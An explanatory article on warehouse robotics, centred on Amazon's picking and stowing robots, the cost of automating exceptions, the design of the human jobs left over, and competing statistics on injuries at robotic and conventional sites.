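This is why a large operator automates exceptions that a small one leaves to people, even if both have the same robots and equally good engineers. The small operator may not actually save the $60,000. If labor costs $29 an hour, 60 cents per exception covers about 74 seconds of work, so 100,000 exceptions take roughly one full-time job. A site that needs somebody on the floor anyway, in case a robot tips over, can't cut that job.

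Rare exceptions stay with people longer because automating them saves less money. If one item in 10,000 leaks and each leak costs $5, a site that handles 10 million items a year loses $5,000 a year. A $500,000 project to automate the handling of leaks would take 100 years to pay for itself at one site, or one year if 100 such sites shared it, excluding equipment costs. An exception a hundred times rarer would probably stay with people at any company.

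A vendor can spread development costs over many small customers, as a large operator does over many sites. But those customers handle different goods, so software trained on torn shoeboxes may be of little use to a company that ships bags of compost.

The accuracy of these calculations depends on how well the site counts exceptions. Innovation Post, an Italian trade publication, recommends measuring the time until an operation is complete, including recovery and later checks, because a faster pick can create more rework. For example, if a new robot saves 2 seconds on each of 1,000 picks but sends 20 more parcels to a repacking table for 2 minutes each, the site saves 33 minutes in picking and loses 40 in repacking. If the two departments report separately, the picking figures will show only the time saved.

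### The first Amazon Picking Challenge

In 2015 robots still could not do most of the work of handling individual goods. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest Amazon held in Seattle that year. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a shelf without human help. Teams knew all 25 possible products in advance, and the shelf was much less crowded than a real warehouse shelf.

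The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items, and about half of them scored no points. According to Correll and colleagues, the best robot managed about 30 sorts an hour with a 16 percent failure rate, while a person could manage about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task, with very few errors.

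Ordinary variation caused many of the failures. A rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which greatly affected whether the cameras recognized it. One promising robot failed because its vacuum hose wound around its arm.

### Amazon's stowing robot

Ten years later, Amazon had a robot that worked at nearly human speed on a related task called stowing, which means putting newly arrived goods into storage. Here, the goods go into fabric shelving units called pods, which mobile robots carry to and from the work area. Elastic bands across the front of each bin in a pod keep the goods in but also obstruct the stowing robot's cameras and tools. People stow more than 14 billion items a year into such pods, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon's engineers.

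The robot follows these steps:

1. A person takes each item out of a tote, checks it for damage or an expired date, keeps out unsuitable goods such as liquids, and places it on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots.
2. A buffer holds up to 32 items, so the robot can choose one that fits the space available.
3. Cameras photograph the pod, and trained models estimate where the goods are behind the bands and how much room the robot could make.
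4. Software matches an item to a bin and chooses a way of inserting it, weighing the chance of success against the time it would take.
5. One manipulator pulls the bands aside. A second pushes the goods in the bin over with a thin aluminum plank, if necessary, and feeds in the new item from small conveyors built into its gripper.
6. Force sensors measure the space created. If there is too little, the robot keeps hold of the item and returns it to the buffer.

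The system had made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked and labeled the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.86% | None |
| Unproductive attempt | 9.31% | Lost time, but the item can go back to the buffer |
| Dropped item | 3.77% | A person has to pick it up |
| Damaged item | 0.24% | The item may be unsaleable |
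| Other defect, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 0.82% | Possible trouble when the pod moves |

The robot succeeded in 91 percent of attempts when the bin already had room, but in only 67 percent when it had to push other goods aside.

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. In a separate test at one robot station, the existing matching software averaged about 308 items an hour and a version that learned from past attempts averaged 326. Both rates are much higher than the robots' March average, perhaps because the test included fewer interruptions. Hudson and colleagues compare the robots with people on speed but not on drops or damage, so their results don't show that the robots were as good as people overall.

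At 224 successful stows an hour and these failure rates, a robot drops an item roughly every six minutes. Sometimes the system doesn't detect the problem, as when a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent and slid to the floor, barely registering on the force sensors. In other cases the system detects a problem but continues. When the bands still cover part of the opening, the robot attempts the stow anyway, because 60 percent of those attempts succeed and each takes only a few more seconds. The engineers say this has to change as they install more robots, because a dropped item also takes up a person's time.

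The system therefore leaves people with checking, feeding and picking up. WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*, a public broadcaster's report on a site in Delaware, gives Amazon's figure for average pay and benefits as $29 an hour. At that rate, labor would cost about 12 cents an item for a person stowing 243 items an hour, and 4.3 cents an item for a person feeding three robots that each stow 224 items an hour. If each defect costs 60 cents to fix, defects would add another 3.4 cents an item to the robots' cost.

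That leaves about 4.2 cents per item to pay for the robot, or roughly $70,000 a year if it runs 20 hours a day. If a damaged item costs $20 to replace, damage adds 5.7 cents per successful stow, making people cheaper even if the robot is free. The engineers likewise say the system can be commercially viable only if damage is very rare.

Using the robot for only part of the task may be best. The engineers estimate that if robots filled only the top rows of the pods, people would stow 4.5 percent faster overall and would no longer need stepladders.

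### Deployments in late 2026

Most of Amazon's more than one million robots are wheeled platforms that carry shelves, according to *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Robots still handle individual products much less often than they move them around. Vulcan, which appears to be the name of both the stowing system and a related picking robot, works at sites in Spokane and Hamburg. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to use Vulcan more widely only in 2027, though it expects its total number of robot arms to more than double this year.

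Sealed packages are easier for robots to handle because they have flat surfaces and labels, and nobody has to fit them between other goods on a shelf. Amazon's Robin arms lift them from a conveyor with suction cups. *Amazon showcases its newest technology at Tracy center*, a local newspaper's 2022 account of a tour, published by TTownMedia, reported that each arm handled up to 400 packages an hour. GeekWire reported Amazon's claim that 1,000 Robin arms had handled about a billion packages in a year, or about 114 per arm per hour, averaged over the whole year. Some arms probably started partway through that year, and all must have been idle at times, but the difference shows why maximum speed is a poor basis for a cost estimate.

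Mobile robots that share space with people are also spreading slowly. Amazon's Proteus, which moves carts weighing close to 400 kilograms, was in use at 25 American centers in June 2026, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*. A new version that follows conversational instructions was still in laboratory tests, and Amazon planned to bring it to Europe in the first half of 2027. STARK, a system that lifts full totes onto carts, should reach 15 European sites by 2027 after a pilot in Barcelona, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

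There is less evidence on humanoid robots, and most of it comes from their makers. In November 2025 the American company Figure said its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, or about 72 an hour. It also said it had since retired that model. Loading known parts into a fixture is a limited task, and so is moving totes, which is mostly what the Digit robots described earlier do. Doing either doesn't show that a humanoid could take over the varied work left to people, such as repacking torn cartons.

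Zebra Technologies is winding down its mobile robot business, which it built around its $290 million purchase of Fetch Robotics, according to Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*. In November 2025 the American grocer Kroger said it would close three automated warehouses that used technology from the British company Ocado. Neither decision proves that the robots worked badly, because a supplier may lose to competitors and an automated warehouse can lose money if it gets too few orders.

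### Jobs made of leftovers

If a company automates every task it can and gives people the rest, nobody has designed the resulting jobs. Their tasks have little in common except that machines can't yet do them cheaply or safely. Bainbridge warned that these tasks include the hardest cases, and they can also include some of the dullest.

One task that stays with people is feeding Amazon's stowing robots. Three robots that each stow 224 items an hour need 672 items, or one every 5.4 seconds. If the robots reach their design target of 300 an hour, the person feeding them has 4 seconds to inspect each item and place it the right way up. The engineers chose a person for this step because people are good at spotting damage and solving problems, but 4 seconds per item leaves little time for either. The job also seems to conflict with the principle in European machinery law that designers should avoid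 letting the machine set the work rate.

Amazon replies that robots take over the worst physical work, which is partly true. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at its site in Tracy, California, used to walk about 10 miles a day as a picker, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). Mobile robots now bring the shelves to the picker. But walking also rested the picker's arms. Someone who used to spend 60 percent of a shift walking and 40 percent picking, and who now only picks, reaches two and a half times as often per hour. Robots can therefore make the job less tiring overall while putting more strain on the shoulders.

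### Injuries and the pace of work

The injury records fit this pattern. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones and found 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones at the robotic sites. According to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an article from Greenwood's university, George Mason, severe injuries are those that cause people to miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties instead.

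With these percentages, total injuries rise if non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of injuries at a conventional site. For example, if a conventional site has 60 severe and 40 non-severe injuries, a comparable robotic site would have 36 and 71, for a total of 107 instead of 100. Most people would still choose the robotic site if the severe injuries include crushed hands and the others are sore wrists, although a strain that never fully heals can end a career in manual work.

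Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times as high. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) notes that nobody independently verified those posts, and that the injury comparison, which drew partly on records from 2016 to 2019, can't establish how safe Amazon's network is in 2026.

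The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, found that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54 percent above the rate at its other sites, according to figures quoted by OnLabor, a blog about labor law. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 40 percent fall, because the coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker either misses work or moves to lighter duties, which combines both of the researchers' categories. The two results agree fully only if about 80 percent of the serious injuries at the conventional sites were of the milder kind. If the share was lower, other differences between the buildings or the methods must explain the remaining gap.

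In December 2024, after an 18-month investigation, a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders concluded that Amazon's warehouses had 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to Infobae. It also found that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers over the previous seven years. An interim Senate report had called sales peaks a "major cause" of injuries, according to Automated Warehouse's *Warehouse safety can improve with automation, says Locus Robotics*. These comparisons cover Amazon as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of its robots from that of its targets. Another company could buy the same robots and set lower targets.

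The unions' figures for 2024 are similar. Amazon employed 39 percent of American warehouse workers and had 56 percent of the serious injuries, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Those shares imply a serious injury rate about twice that of all other warehouses combined.

Amazon objects that some of these reports use old data. According to the company's own figures in iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots*, its global rate of recordable incidents has fallen 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of incidents that cause lost time has fallen 70 percent. If both figures are accurate, milder injuries fell much less than serious ones. For example, if half of the incidents in 2019 caused lost time, the rate for the other half fell by only about 16 percent. This pattern would fit the finding that automation mainly prevents severe injuries, but it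 would also fit a policy of moving more injured people to light duties instead of sending them home.

The choice of rate can also favor the employer. If workers at a robotic site have 77 percent more strains but each handles twice as many items, strains per item fall by about 11 percent. The company can accurately report fewer strains per item even though workers face more risk per hour.

### The coordinators at Tracy

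Automation also creates jobs that involve judgment. At Tracy, Briana Brager watches over the robots and sends colleagues to stopped equipment and stuck packages, a role they call the "quarterback". According to IBTimes UK, which summarizes a visit by Business Insider, she started as a picker about two years ago, trained intensively for two weeks and then shadowed others. She says "We call the shots" and finds the new job less physically demanding.

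Unlike a worker who feeds a robot, she decides which problem to handle first and can send someone to fix it. Two weeks of training may be enough to deal with stuck packages, but probably not to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Hers is a single account, apparently from an interview during a visit that Amazon hosted, so it doesn't show how common such jobs are or how supervisors usually experience them.

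Other people at Tracy handle damaged, mislabeled and misplaced goods and still load the trailers, according to Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*, a Swedish account of the same visit. Amazon is studying whether to automate the loading too. Amazon says that at another Californian site, 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vests that let them walk among the robots, for example to fetch an item that has fallen from a pod.

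Amazon says its Tracy warehouse employs more than 3,000 people, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023, and attributes the growth mainly to customer demand. New warehouses usually hire as they fill up, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of robots. Khan, a manager, estimates that one Robin arm does sorting work that used to take two to seven people. The estimate doesn't show how many people moved to other work or how many jobs the company never created.

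Amazon also says that its advanced sites have about 30 percent more maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs. The number of added jobs depends on how many there were before. If a site with 3,000 workers had 100 such jobs, it would gain 30, or 1 percent of its workforce. According to iProUP, the New York Times reported in 2025 on internal projections that Amazon could need 160,000 fewer workers than otherwise expected by 2027 and 600,000 fewer by 2033. Amazon said these were projections, not decisions. A company can hire more people at one growing site while needing far fewer overall than it would have without robots.

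Most of the remaining workers won't become coordinators, so the design of the ordinary jobs matters more. A site could rotate people between feeding robots, repacking damaged goods and helping technicians, which would vary their movements and teach them how the machines fail. It could also slow the pace by having each person feed two stowing robots instead of three. Workers would then have 8 seconds per item instead of 5.4, and the labor cost of this step would rise from 4.3 to 6.5 cents an item. On 10 million items a year, that adds about $216,000, not counting any savings from preventing strains or from damaged goods that a less hurried worker might catch.
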